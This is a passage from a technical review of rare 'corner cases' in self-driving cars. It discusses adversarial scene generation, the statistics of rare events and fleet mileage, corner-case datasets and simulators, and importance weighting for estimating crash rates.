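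This gain is much smaller than the 92% relative reduction in ScenePilot, but it is better evidence that the dangerous scenes themselves helped, because the control networks also had extra training. Xie and colleagues ran an open-loop test, checking the planned paths for collisions without letting the networks drive the car, so the test cannot show whether small errors build up over several seconds. For closed-loop driving, where the car follows its own plans, they report only that the training can help.

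### Whether hard cases distort what a policy learns

In principle, starting more training episodes near the boundary need not distort the policy. If the policy observes the full state and can represent any rule for choosing actions, the best action in each state does not depend on where the episode began. The extra starts then only speed up learning in those states.

Real policies do not observe everything, so they must sometimes choose one action for several different situations. Suppose a policy knows only that there is a vehicle ahead. Failing to brake hard in an emergency has a cost of 20, and braking hard when there is no emergency has a cost of 1, because it delays the passengers and may cause a rear-end crash. If p is the share of emergencies, braking hard is the better choice when

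20p > 1 − p

or when p is more than about 5%. On ordinary roads p might be 1%, so the policy should not brake hard every time. If half of the training episodes are emergencies, it will learn to do so. The same policy could have fewer collisions in dangerous test scenes and drive worse everywhere else. Better sensors reduce this problem because they let the policy tell the two situations apart.

One example is the tendency to stop that Ruan and colleagues guarded against. They also warn that relying heavily on highly adversarial scenes can harm normal driving, citing a 2019 paper on adversarial training in general. However, they tested the fine-tuned policies on generated dangerous scenes, so the results do not show how those policies drive in ordinary traffic.

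Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, tested normal driving after several kinds of training. They argue that seeking out risk or failure may bias training towards worst cases. All their policies learned in the MetaDrive simulator for up to 300,000 steps, using the same 400 recorded Waymo scenes or variants of them. One group replayed the recordings, one went from easy to difficult scenes, and one used closed-loop adversarial training, which keeps generating dangerous variants as the policy improves. A fourth followed a six-stage schedule Ye and colleagues had derived from an evolutionary search. They trained five policies with each method and tested them on new scenes from Waymo and nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives.

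| Training | Overall score | Collisions, Waymo | Collisions, nuScenes | Left the road, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 78.6 | 18.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Easy to difficult | 79.8 | 15.2% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 16.2% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Six stages | 82.7 | 13.2% | 21.9% | 5.3% |

Adversarial training did not make ordinary driving worse overall. Compared with replay, it reduced collisions by about two percentage points on both datasets. On nuScenes, it had the lowest average collision rate of the four but also the highest rate of leaving the road. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between the five policies, so the table is weak evidence for either harm or a large benefit.

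The six-stage schedule did best overall. It put fast, dense traffic in the third stage, then moved to sparse traffic on more complicated roads, and spent the last 50,000 steps on calm scenes with long gaps, so it did not simply become harder. Ye and colleagues interpret the last stage as a way to keep skills and make behaviour consistent, but they did not test the schedule without this stage, so its value is uncertain. Finding the schedule took another 3 million training steps. The search used some nuScenes scenes to compare candidates, but not the ones in the final test.

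### Cases that are too hard to learn from

A policy learns from a starting state only if different actions there lead to different results. If it fails every time, it has no example of a better action, and if it always succeeds, it has little to correct. If the chance of success is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. In the braking example, a half-trained policy may crash every time from 26 metres, even though stopping is possible. It might learn more at first from 40 metres, where it sometimes stops in time.

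*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) applies this idea by generating dangerous scenes that have a solution and choosing among them by predicting how likely the current policy is to succeed. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the method needed 59% of the training steps to reach the same level and had reduced the crash rate by 26% by the end. Scenes with a solution trained the policy better than unconstrained ones, and choosing scenes by up-to-date predictions worked better than using a fixed order or the policy's past results. The best starting states therefore move towards the boundary as the policy improves. A fixed set of boundary states, like the one used for the cart-pole, may be too hard early on unless a simple controller already handles most of the task.

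Repeated training on a scenario may also fail when a solution exists. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies in CARLA on a pedestrian who steps out from in front of a parked truck. A policy that learned only by trial and error still had collisions after long training, and its reward kept fluctuating. The policy chose a new action only every half second. A car moving at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time, so an action chosen just before the pedestrian appears can use up much of the room to stop.

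Their own method hands control to an expert when a learned model predicts danger or is very uncertain. The policy then trains on the expert's actions, with more weight on those that seem better than its own. In the pedestrian scene, the expert had learned from human driving and corrections. With the expert's help, the policy gradually learned to avoid the pedestrian and drive less hesitantly.

Hu and colleagues also used 500 recorded Waymo scenes, alternating between making the surrounding traffic more dangerous and improving the policy. On 100 test scenes, a standard reinforcement-learning policy collided in 43.8% of the dangerous versions and 21.2% of the normal ones. A policy that learned to predict danger, but had no expert, collided in 29.0% and 12.4%. Adding the expert lowered the rates to 13.2% and 8.8%. Training in dangerous traffic therefore did not prevent the policy from performing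 well in normal traffic.

The expert in the Waymo experiment was itself a policy trained by standard reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. Since that training evidently produced a useful expert, the experiment does not show that training without an expert must fail. The assisted policy also had the benefit of the expert's earlier training, which the standard policy did not have.

Over 80 trials with a small ground robot on four indoor courses, a standard reinforcement-learning policy reached the goal 47 times. A policy that imitated an expert's demonstrations and corrections reached it 70 times, and Hu and colleagues' method reached it every time. In these tests, expert guidance alone was therefore enough for most of the improvement over trial and error. Hu and colleagues note that takeovers require supervision and may make early training more cautious, and that the danger signal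 can be wrong when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual.

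## Whether enough corner cases can be gathered by driving

A fleet spends nearly all its time in uneventful traffic, so it records few corner cases. These recordings can have little effect on training because the ordinary ones far outnumber them. Some dangerous situations are so rare that even a large fleet may never encounter them.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse how rare events get lost in training. A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters along a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would improve its average result. The training algorithm can't average over all possible driving, so it estimates the gradient from n samples:

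μ₁ = (1/n) · Σ Y(i)

where Y(i) is the gradient from sample i. Liu and Feng divide driving into ordinary situations, A, and critical situations, B, which make up a fraction ρ of the data. They assume that the gradients from A cancel out on average, so that all the useful signal comes from B. The algorithm could then set every gradient from A to zero and still get the right answer on average. Call this second estimate μ₂.

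Their theorem compares how widely the two estimates scatter around the true gradient:

Var(μ₁) ≥ Var(μ₂) / ρ

This result needs a further assumption, that the size of a squared gradient does not depend on whether the situation is critical:

E[Y² · I(B)] = E[Y²] · ρ

where I(B) is 1 in a critical situation and 0 otherwise. The proof is short. If μ is the true gradient, one sample contributes a variance of ρ·E[Y²] − μ² to the second estimate. That is at most ρ·(E[Y²] − μ²), which is ρ times the variance it contributes to the first.

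Liu and Feng suggest 10⁻⁶ as a typical value of ρ, so using all the data makes the variance at least a million times as large. Suppose every ordinary sample has a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every critical sample has a gradient of +1. The true gradient is then 10⁻⁶. To estimate it with a standard error of 10%, the algorithm needs about 10¹⁴ samples if it uses them all, but only about 10⁸ if it sets the ordinary gradients to zero. The fleet still has to record all 10⁸ samples to find the roughly 100 critical ones among them.

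The published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), writes the factor as 10ʳ, where r = −log₁₀ ρ is the rarity, and describes the variance as growing exponentially with r. This is the same result as before, since 10ʳ = 1/ρ.

Liu and Feng say the independence assumption holds best at the start of training, when the network's random parameters largely determine the gradients. But a new network still has to learn ordinary driving, such as how to stay in its lane, so the gradients from A do not yet cancel out. Later these gradients may nearly cancel, but by then they may also be small. If the ordinary gradients in the example shrink to ±0.001, using all the data only doubles the variance. Liu and Feng say neither condition has to hold exactly, but the factor of a million depends on both.

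The conditions better fit their own application, which is training simulated vehicles to attack the car under test. Those vehicles learn almost nothing about attacking from uneventful traffic.

### Which recordings carry information

Training only on B requires a way to recognise it, and Liu and Feng stress that this is hard. Crash recordings alone may not be enough, because they provide penalties but no examples of success. The training data also needs near misses in which the car escaped. Parts of a crash recording may be useless for training, such as the quiet seconds before another driver swerves.

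The gradient also depends on the network's current parameters, so the informative set changes as the network learns. B is therefore close to the tester's definition of a corner case, a situation that one particular system gets wrong, but B also includes near misses.

Common methods for rebalancing data usually handle fewer than 1,000 ordinary examples for each rare one, according to Liu and Feng, whereas in driving the ratio can exceed a million. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, tried to find the critical states at ratios above 10,000. Their method discards clearly harmless states, trains a classifier on the rest, and then fine-tunes it using only episodes that ended in failure. It beat older methods on a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker, both far simpler than traffic.

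Tesla has proposed finding informative moments with what it calls shadow mode, which compares what its software would have done with what the human driver did. Liu and Feng found no details of it in the literature. Such a comparison would miss any situation where the software and the driver make the same mistake.

### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

Driving also has to supply evidence that the finished system is safe. If fatal crashes happen at random at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a fleet must drive far enough without a fatal crash to bring this probability down to 5%:

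n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 1 per 100 million miles, n is about 300 million miles.

The research institute RAND made this calculation well known in 2016. It used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million failure-free miles (quoted in Smith, 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that aerospace researchers had published forerunners of the argument almost 25 years earlier.

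RAND's Susan Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had then driven more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and was adding more than 4 million a week, according to its safety update that month.

This distance is enough only if there has been no fatal crash. The website Failure First counts two deaths in accidents involving Waymo cars from 2021 to 2025, but gives no details of the crashes. If the deaths occurred in separate crashes, the same test would require about 630 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's public figures combine fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury, and its mileage is already enough to show a big reduction in this larger category compared with human drivers.

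A fleet also needs some luck to pass the test unless its cars are much safer than human drivers. The table assumes a human rate of 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles and a fleet that drives 300 million miles.

| True safety of the fleet | Expected fatal crashes | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| 20% fewer fatal crashes | 2.4 | 9% |
| 90% fewer fatal crashes | 0.3 | 74% |

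Small improvements therefore take a great deal of driving to prove. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that proving a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. It also criticizes such estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. According to *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, the advantage of a car ten times better than human drivers could be proven sooner, but the first cars probably won't be that good.

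The human benchmark is also uncertain. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. That change alone raises the required distance from 272 to 303 million miles.

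The units also differ, because the national rate counts each death once, over the miles driven by all vehicles, while a fleet counts every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. Waymo notes that police-reported US crashes in 2022 involved about 1.8 vehicles each. If fatal crashes also tend to involve more than one vehicle, a fleet of average human drivers would have more fatal crashes per mile than expected from the national death rate.

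Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also points out that every software update may invalidate earlier experience, as may every change in where and how the cars operate. A software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. At 4 million miles a week, one software version would have to stay unchanged for 75 weeks to reach 300 million miles.

The formula also treats crashes as independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, say this assumption is clearly wrong in general, because all the cars share the same software defects and one event can affect many of them at once. Their examples include a blizzard, Halloween costumes and a coordinated cyberattack. A fleet with a perfect record could have many crashes the first day something like this happened, before engineers had time to respond.

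### How often a fleet meets a rare event

The same arithmetic gives the number of training cases that driving supplies. The table uses Waymo's 271.3 million miles and a pace of 4 million miles a week.

| Frequency per mile | Expected encounters so far | Average time between encounters | Chance of none so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 271 | Under 2 days | Practically zero |
| 10⁻⁷ | 27 | 2.5 weeks | Practically zero |
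| 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 | 25 weeks | 7% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.27 | 5 years | 76% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | 48 years | 97% |

A fleet of this size routinely collects events that occur once per million miles. In 2016, the developer with 1.3 million miles would have encountered such an event about once. Events that occur once per 100 million miles are still scarce. Collecting 100 examples of one, as in the gradient calculation, would take 10 billion miles, or 48 years at the present pace.

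Tesla's cars drive much farther, but under human supervision. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reports a total of nearly 7.3 billion miles by January 2026, enough for about 73 encounters with an event that occurs on average once per 100 million miles. Tesla can train on these encounters only if it can find them in the recordings. The human driver may also take over before the software makes a mistake.

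### Koopman's long-tail argument

Even with a large fleet, fixing the problems found by driving may help little. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at NASA, compares two imaginary cars. Each has completed a billion miles of testing and meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average.

Two hypothetical cars each meet a surprise about once per million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Engineers see each kind about ten times during testing, so they have a good chance of fixing them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so almost all of the roughly 1,000 surprises it meets in testing are of different kinds. Fixing those 1,000 kinds leaves 99,000, which reduces the risk by 1% and raises the average distance between surprises from 1.00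 to 1.01 million miles.

Halving the second car's risk in this way would take about 69 billion miles of driving, or more than 300 years at 4 million miles a week, compared with only 69 million miles for the first car. The two cars have the same crash rate before testing, so a developer cannot tell from the rate alone which kind of car it has.

Koopman seems to disagree with Liu and Feng about the shape of the tail because they are answering different questions. Liu and Feng, who call the shape "not essential", ask how hard it is to learn one kind of event, which depends on how rare that event is. Koopman asks how much safer the car becomes after a thousand repairs, which depends on how many other kinds of event there are and how the risk is spread among them.

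In his 2026 essay, Koopman compares collecting driving data to buying a million lottery tickets to learn about the payouts. The tickets would almost certainly not include the grand prize, whose odds are about 1 in 292 million. Many of the cases missing from driving data are combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian waiting to cross, so the car should stop and then drive on once the way is clear. If a road worker is holding a similar sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign.

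*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that we should expect so many cases because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that fixing one corner does not fix the others. However, one change can sometimes help in several corners. A car that slows down whenever it cannot see as far as its stopping distance is safer on an icy street, in fog and behind a parked lorry, even if its developer has recorded only one of these.

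### Hazards that are not equally rare

The toy case assumes all the hazards are equally likely. Suppose instead that half the risk comes from 50 hazards at 10⁻⁸ per mile each and the other half from 50,000 hazards at 10⁻¹¹ each. After a billion miles, the fleet has probably met all of the first group and about 500 of the second. Fixing these 550 hazards, about 1% of the total, removes just over half the risk. Fixing those first met in the next billion miles would remove only about 1% of the remaining risk.

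Repeated failures help to distinguish these cases. Before any repairs, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises in Koopman's second example are of a kind seen only once, compared with only about half in the mixed example. The share of one-off surprises is a rough estimate of the risk from hazards nobody has met yet.

Waymo's recalls suggest that some hazards are more common than others, since the same faults kept recurring, but recalls over-represent recurring faults. To estimate the remaining risk, researchers would need a company's full list of failures, including one-off events. They would also have to decide which events count as the same hazard. A school bus could be one hazard, or dozens if each layout of road and children is counted separately.

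Developers also try to make each repair cover more than the event that prompted it. Mobileye describes a tool that generates a hypothesis about why the software failed, searches the company's recordings for similar scenes and uses the matching ones for training. If each repair in Koopman's example covered ten hazards, 1,000 repairs would remove nearly 10% of the risk instead of 1%. Mobileye's description does not show how much each repair covers in practice.

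Fixes may also fail. Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is hard to train out of end-to-end systems. School-bus violations recurred after Waymo's fix, although a remote worker's wrong answer contributed to one of them.

### What near misses add

If a hazard causes a crash once per 100 million miles and a near miss 100 times as often, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week records about four near misses a week but only two crashes a year. Koopman, Kane and Black accept that a company could argue for releasing an immature system on the grounds that it will monitor unusual events closely and respond to near misses before a similar case causes harm. They add that the argument must account for hazards that affect many cars at once.

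The school-bus recall is some evidence that this can work, since Waymo changed the software before it knew of any collision caused by the fault. But a car can only report a near miss that it detects. If its sensors miss a pedestrian as it drives close by, its records may look normal.

### Cases the model has never seen

A policy does not need a recording of every situation if it can apply what it learned elsewhere. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, and suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could supply some of the missing knowledge. Tech Brew (2026) reports a similar industry claim that end-to-end models with more reasoning ability can work through scenarios that were not in their training data.

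Waymo's move to Atlanta provides some evidence that much of what its software had learned elsewhere carried over. Waymo reports that its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over more than 5.4 million miles there. This comparison mostly tests ordinary driving in a new place. Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.2, so they would also have had none about 30% of the time.

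Waymo's cars faced a harder test during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that hundreds of them stalled and blocked traffic across the city, and says they had no training for the event. Stopping is usually safer than guessing, but many cars stopping at once can block traffic across a city.

Waymo (2026) says that using fewer, larger models lets it benefit from the scaling laws behind recent progress in language models, by which performance improves predictably with model size and data. But it does not rely on generalisation alone, and still calls the separate layer that checks each planned path "non-negotiable".

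Koopman doubts that companies will solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future, and argues that they already use remote assistants to compensate. An assistant can supply judgement that the software lacks, but only if the car detects that it needs help, and Koopman warns that learned software tends to be overconfident in these situations. The assistant then needs perhaps tens of seconds to understand the scene, and enough control over the car to act. Companies would also need enough assistants for an event like the power cut, when many cars may request help at once.

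## Whether searched-for and simulated cases can replace rare real ones

Developers can search existing recordings for rare events, program cars to save unusual moments, or stage the events in a simulator, rather than wait for a fleet to encounter them by chance. Each method needs a rule for which cases to keep, and that rule in effect defines a corner case.

### Searching recorded driving

An early public collection, *CODA* (2022), contains 1,500 real street scenes with about four unusual objects in each, such as a dog crossing the road. Object detectors trained on large driving datasets did badly on it, with a mean average recall (a measure of how many of the objects they found) of at most 12.8%.

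Newer collections also test how a system plans its path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) released one from Waymo's logs, and *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a larger one from the logs of Motional, another developer of driverless cars. Two smaller sets appear in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) and *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026).

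| Collection | Size | What gets a scene in |
|---|---|---|
| *CODA* | 1,500 scenes | An unusual object |
| Xu and colleagues | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds | Search rules for 11 categories, then human review |
| Huang and colleagues | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds | An unusual event that changed how the recorded car drove |
| *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds | Bad weather, road closures, accidents, and whatever is uncommon in the recordings |
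| *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* | 1,000 test scenes | Things that written scene descriptions seldom mention |

All five rules start from rarity, and none calculates whether the car still had room to stop. They differ in what they treat as rare. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* treats night driving as rare because 88% of its scenarios take place by day. By that standard, an ordinary commute in the dark winter months may count as a corner case.

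*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* uses a language model to list the elements of each scene, then gives each element an inverse document frequency. This is usually ln(N/n) for an element that appears in n of N descriptions. An element in 10 of 100,000 descriptions scores 9.2, and an element in half of them scores 0.7. The score would pick out a horse on the road but could easily miss an icy street with low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian, because each of those elements is common.

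An AI model rated the difficulty of Motional's clips, and human experts confirmed 82% of those above the cut-off. The clips also had to be relevant, so an unusual event counted only if it made the recorded car brake, yield, stop or change lanes. This rule excludes harmless oddities, but it would also exclude a hazard that the car failed to detect and drove past.

Waymo's rules flag situations such as an oncoming vehicle cutting across the car's path or a cyclist losing control. On 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search kept 0.1% of the miles. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, which left 0.03%, or about 2,000 miles. At 25 mph, a 20-second segment covers 0.14 miles, so 2,000 miles would hold about 14,000 segments, or one for every 450 miles driven. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would record nearly 9,000 of them a week. Most of these awkward situations are far more common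 than the events that a fleet meets once in 100 million miles.

The rules, published in October 2025, already covered flooded roads and road closures at construction zones. Waymo's cars drove into both in April 2026. The dataset is for outside researchers, and Waymo does not say which examples its own software had trained on, but identifying a type of case evidently does not ensure that the cars can handle it.

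### What the scores measure

In Waymo's benchmark, human raters give three possible five-second paths through each scene a score from 0 to 10. A planner earns the score of a rated path if its own path stays close enough to it after three and five seconds. At 11 metres per second or more, "close enough" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Outside that region, the score shrinks by a factor of

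0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit. A planner that is 1.5 metres to the side of a perfect path after three seconds scores 3.2 at that moment. If it is back in the region after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average is 6.6. No scene can score below 4.

The best 2025 entry that Xu and colleagues describe scored 7.99. In November 2026, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 8.11, the highest score in its comparison, with a planner that examines the parts of the camera images that each candidate path would cross. An average of 8.11 could mean that the planner is fairly good everywhere, or that it is perfect in 68% of scenes and gets the minimum score in the other 32%. Because scores cannot fall below that minimum, a path that hits a pedestrian can score the same as one that takes the wrong turning.

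Training on unusual scenes helps a planner with similar scenes, but it does not replace ordinary data. On Motional's test scenes, the same network scored 65.0 after training on Motional's clips and 52.6 after training on NAVSIM, a collection of mostly ordinary driving. On NAVSIM's own test, a network trained on NAVSIM scored 82.0, and one trained on Motional's clips with extra supervision scored 72.7. Huang and colleagues note that the sensors and scoring also differ, so the gaps do not measure the effect of rarity alone.

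### Triggers in the fleet

A search can find only what the cars have saved. Fleets record far more video than they can upload, so developers install triggers, and a car saves the last few seconds of video only when a trigger's condition is met. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in a 2021 talk that the company had used 221 triggers in its project to replace radar with cameras. One fired when the radar and the cameras disagreed, and another when a detected object flickered in and out of view.

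The kind of corner case a developer collects depends on the condition that triggers collection. A classifier that detects horses finds rare data. A trigger on hard braking finds cars that may have had little room left. Disagreement between two sensors, or between the software and a human driver, may indicate a failure of that particular system.

Triggers also fire when nothing interesting has happened. Suppose an event occurs once per million miles and its trigger gives a false alarm once per thousand miles. In a week, a fleet that drives 4 million miles would save 4 real examples and 4,000 false ones, which someone would have to sort.

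In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) used a human driver's takeovers to identify corner cases in the CARLA simulator. One driver steered while seeing only the output of a segmentation network. A second driver saw the normal picture and took over when a collision threatened. Each takeover ended the drive and saved its last three seconds. Because the network was deliberately undertrained, takeovers happened every 3.3 km on average. These cases fit the tester's definition well, since a driver with a better view could avoid the danger.

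They replaced 1,500 ordinary training frames with frames from 50 of these cases, all involving pedestrians, and repeated the drives with fully trained networks. The mean distance to a takeover rose from 7.7 to 13.8 km. A network trained on extra pedestrians without the dangerous moments averaged only 7.5 km, so more pedestrians alone did not help. But the three averages come from only 13, 11 and 21 takeovers. Dividing the total distance by the number of takeovers gives a smaller improvement, from 9.3 to 13.9 km, which could easily be due to chance.

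### Staging cases in a simulator

The simplest way to generate cases is to write them by hand. *3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues, 2024) describes 32 cases programmed in CARLA, each with nine weather settings. They include luggage that falls off a car roof and an advertisement that resembles a stop sign.

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic instead. Their simulated cars at first chose each action as often as drivers in recorded traffic did. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them only for crashes involving the car under test. The researchers clustered the crashes and kept typical examples of each group, along with outliers that fitted none. This method collects failures of one system, but it rewards unavoidable crashes as much as avoidable ones.

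Training such attackers also suffers from the curse of rarity. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), from the same group, addressed this by removing the uneventful moments from the training data and joining up the critical ones. The trained vehicles drive normally most of the time and attack only at selected moments. The paper reports that this made safety testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

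Recent generators add language models and realistic images. Huang, Ma and Ke (2026), in *CARLA-GS*, turn a recorded drive into a dangerous one in five steps:

1. They rebuild the recorded street from three cameras as a cloud of small coloured blobs, called Gaussians, which a computer can draw from new viewpoints. Each vehicle is a separate object that they can move. A scene of 100 frames takes about two hours on one graphics card.
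2. A language model receives the recent positions, speeds and headings of all vehicles, plus a type of dangerous behaviour. It chooses which vehicle will misbehave and which side of the ego vehicle it will threaten, and estimates the time to collision.
3. A second call to the language model produces a timed list of points for that vehicle to pass through, ending at a point on the chosen side.
4. CARLA drives a simulated vehicle along these points with a standard feedback controller, which smooths out movements that a real car could not make.
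5. The program puts the resulting motion back into the rebuilt street and draws what the ego vehicle's cameras would have seen.

In one example, the language model picked a car ahead of the ego vehicle, chose the front side and estimated one second to collision. The car, which had kept a safe distance in the recording, then braked and nearly caused a rear-end crash.

They made 85 such scenes from eight Waymo recordings. The time to collision fell below one second in 92.5% of them, compared with 73.8% for random movements and 61.3% for fixed rules. But the vehicle reached the intended side in only 43.8%, and manual inspection found only 29.4% of the language model's outputs valid, so a generator can evidently produce dangerous scenes even when most of its plans are faulty.

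Time to collision is only a rough substitute for the control theorist's boundary because it ignores braking distance. Above 16 metres per second, a car one second from a stationary obstacle cannot stop in time, even on a dry road. Some of the 92.5% may therefore be crashes that no driver could avoid. ScenePilot's feasibility score is meant to exclude such crashes. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) ranks scenes by a weighted sum that also includes distance, lane departure and comfort, but this does not test whether a collision could be avoided either.

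### Generated video and world models

Developers also train world models to generate sensor data directly. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) produces video for several cameras at once. In February 2026, Waymo announced a model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates matching camera and lidar data. Its demonstrations included simulated scenes of a tornado and an elephant. Choosing scenes because they are strange follows the data-based definition of a corner case.

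Dashcams have filmed many rare events, but only through the windscreen, whereas driving networks need views from several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out the camera's motion from the real video and then generates only the missing side and rear views.

To test the result, they fine-tuned a driving network, Alpamayo R1, and let it drive in simulated versions of rare events.

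| Training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random clips and rare events, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

Generated views were nearly as useful as real ones. But random clips, not selected for rare events, account for 85% of the improvement in average score from 0.534 to 0.748. Liu and colleagues say they used 53 events, but the collision rates in the last three rows appear to have a denominator of 18, which would make 11.1% two collisions. Adding more rare events from Waymo's dataset left the average score at 0.748 and raised the collision rate to 5.6%. Scores improved for cyclists and work zones but fell at complex intersections. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between Waymo's intersections and those in the test.

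### From staged crashes to a real-world rate

A simulator that causes crashes on purpose does not directly show how often a car would crash on the road. Importance weighting corrects for the distortion. If a run x has probability p(x) in normal traffic and q(x) in the distorted simulation, the tester estimates the failure rate from N runs as

(1/N) · Σ [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x)

where I(x) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose another driver swerves into the car's lane in one of a million normal runs, and the simulator makes this happen in one of a hundred. Each swerve gets a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. In 10,000 runs there are about 100 swerves, and if the car crashes every time, the estimated rate is

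100 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

Without the distortion, the tester would need 100 million runs to see as many swerves.

The method gets harder with more variables, because the weights of independent variables multiply. Suppose other drivers make a series of choices that are 50/50 in normal traffic, and the simulator shifts each to 60/40. The outcome made more likely then has a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and the other has a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 1.04 for one choice and grows exponentially with the number of choices. Dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight gives roughly the number of undistorted runs they are equivalent to.

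| Choices | Average squared weight | What a billion runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 960 million |
| 10 | 1.5 | 665 million |
| 100 | 59 | 17 million |
| 500 | 730 million | 1.4 |

Five cars that each make ten choices a second make 500 choices in ten seconds. If testers distort all of them, a few runs with very large weights determine the result. Testers can limit this problem by distorting only the choices that matter, as dense reinforcement learning does by making vehicles attack only at selected moments.

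In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the method with more than 400 variables. They simulated six cars on a stretch of Californian motorway and distorted the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 numbers in the network that drove the surrounding traffic. They allowed only small changes, to keep the weights stable. The distorted simulation produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the ordinary one. For the rarest events, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, while the same number of ordinary runs gave 20 per million with a standard error of 14.1. Matching the weighted estimate's precision would take about 2.5 times as many ordinary runs, far below the factor of 10,000 in the example.

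Weighting also cannot correct a wrong model of normal traffic. If real drivers swerve ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimate is ten times too low however many runs the tester adds. Nor can weighting account for events that the simulation never produces. The attackers that Sun, Feng and colleagues trained always take the action with the highest learned value, so the simulation misses every crash that begins with a different action. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimate is most useful when the traffic model is accurate, but argue that the search still finds dangerous scenes when it is not.

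### Realistic behaviour and familiar types

A simulated driver can obey the laws of physics and still do something people almost never do, such as deliberately steer into another car. One remedy is to keep simulated drivers close to recorded behaviour, as O'Kelly and colleagues did. They also rank dangerous scenes by their probability in normal traffic, so that engineers can start with the most likely. How much realism a developer needs depends on the purpose. An improbable scene may still expose a real programming error, but it is useless for estimating a crash rate unless the tester knows how improbable it is.

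The side views that Liu and colleagues generate agree with one another much better than those of earlier methods, but they may still not match what was really there. If the dashcam driver swerved to avoid a cyclist alongside, the generated view may show an empty lane. A network trained on that clip would learn to copy a swerve that nothing in view explains.

Another objection is that generators repeat dangers people have already thought of. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 types of scenario from their own driving experience. They dropped those their simulator could not easily show, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, and placed the remaining types, more than 50, in over 230 scenarios. Huang, Ma and Ke used only three types: sudden braking, cutting in and drifting out of lane.

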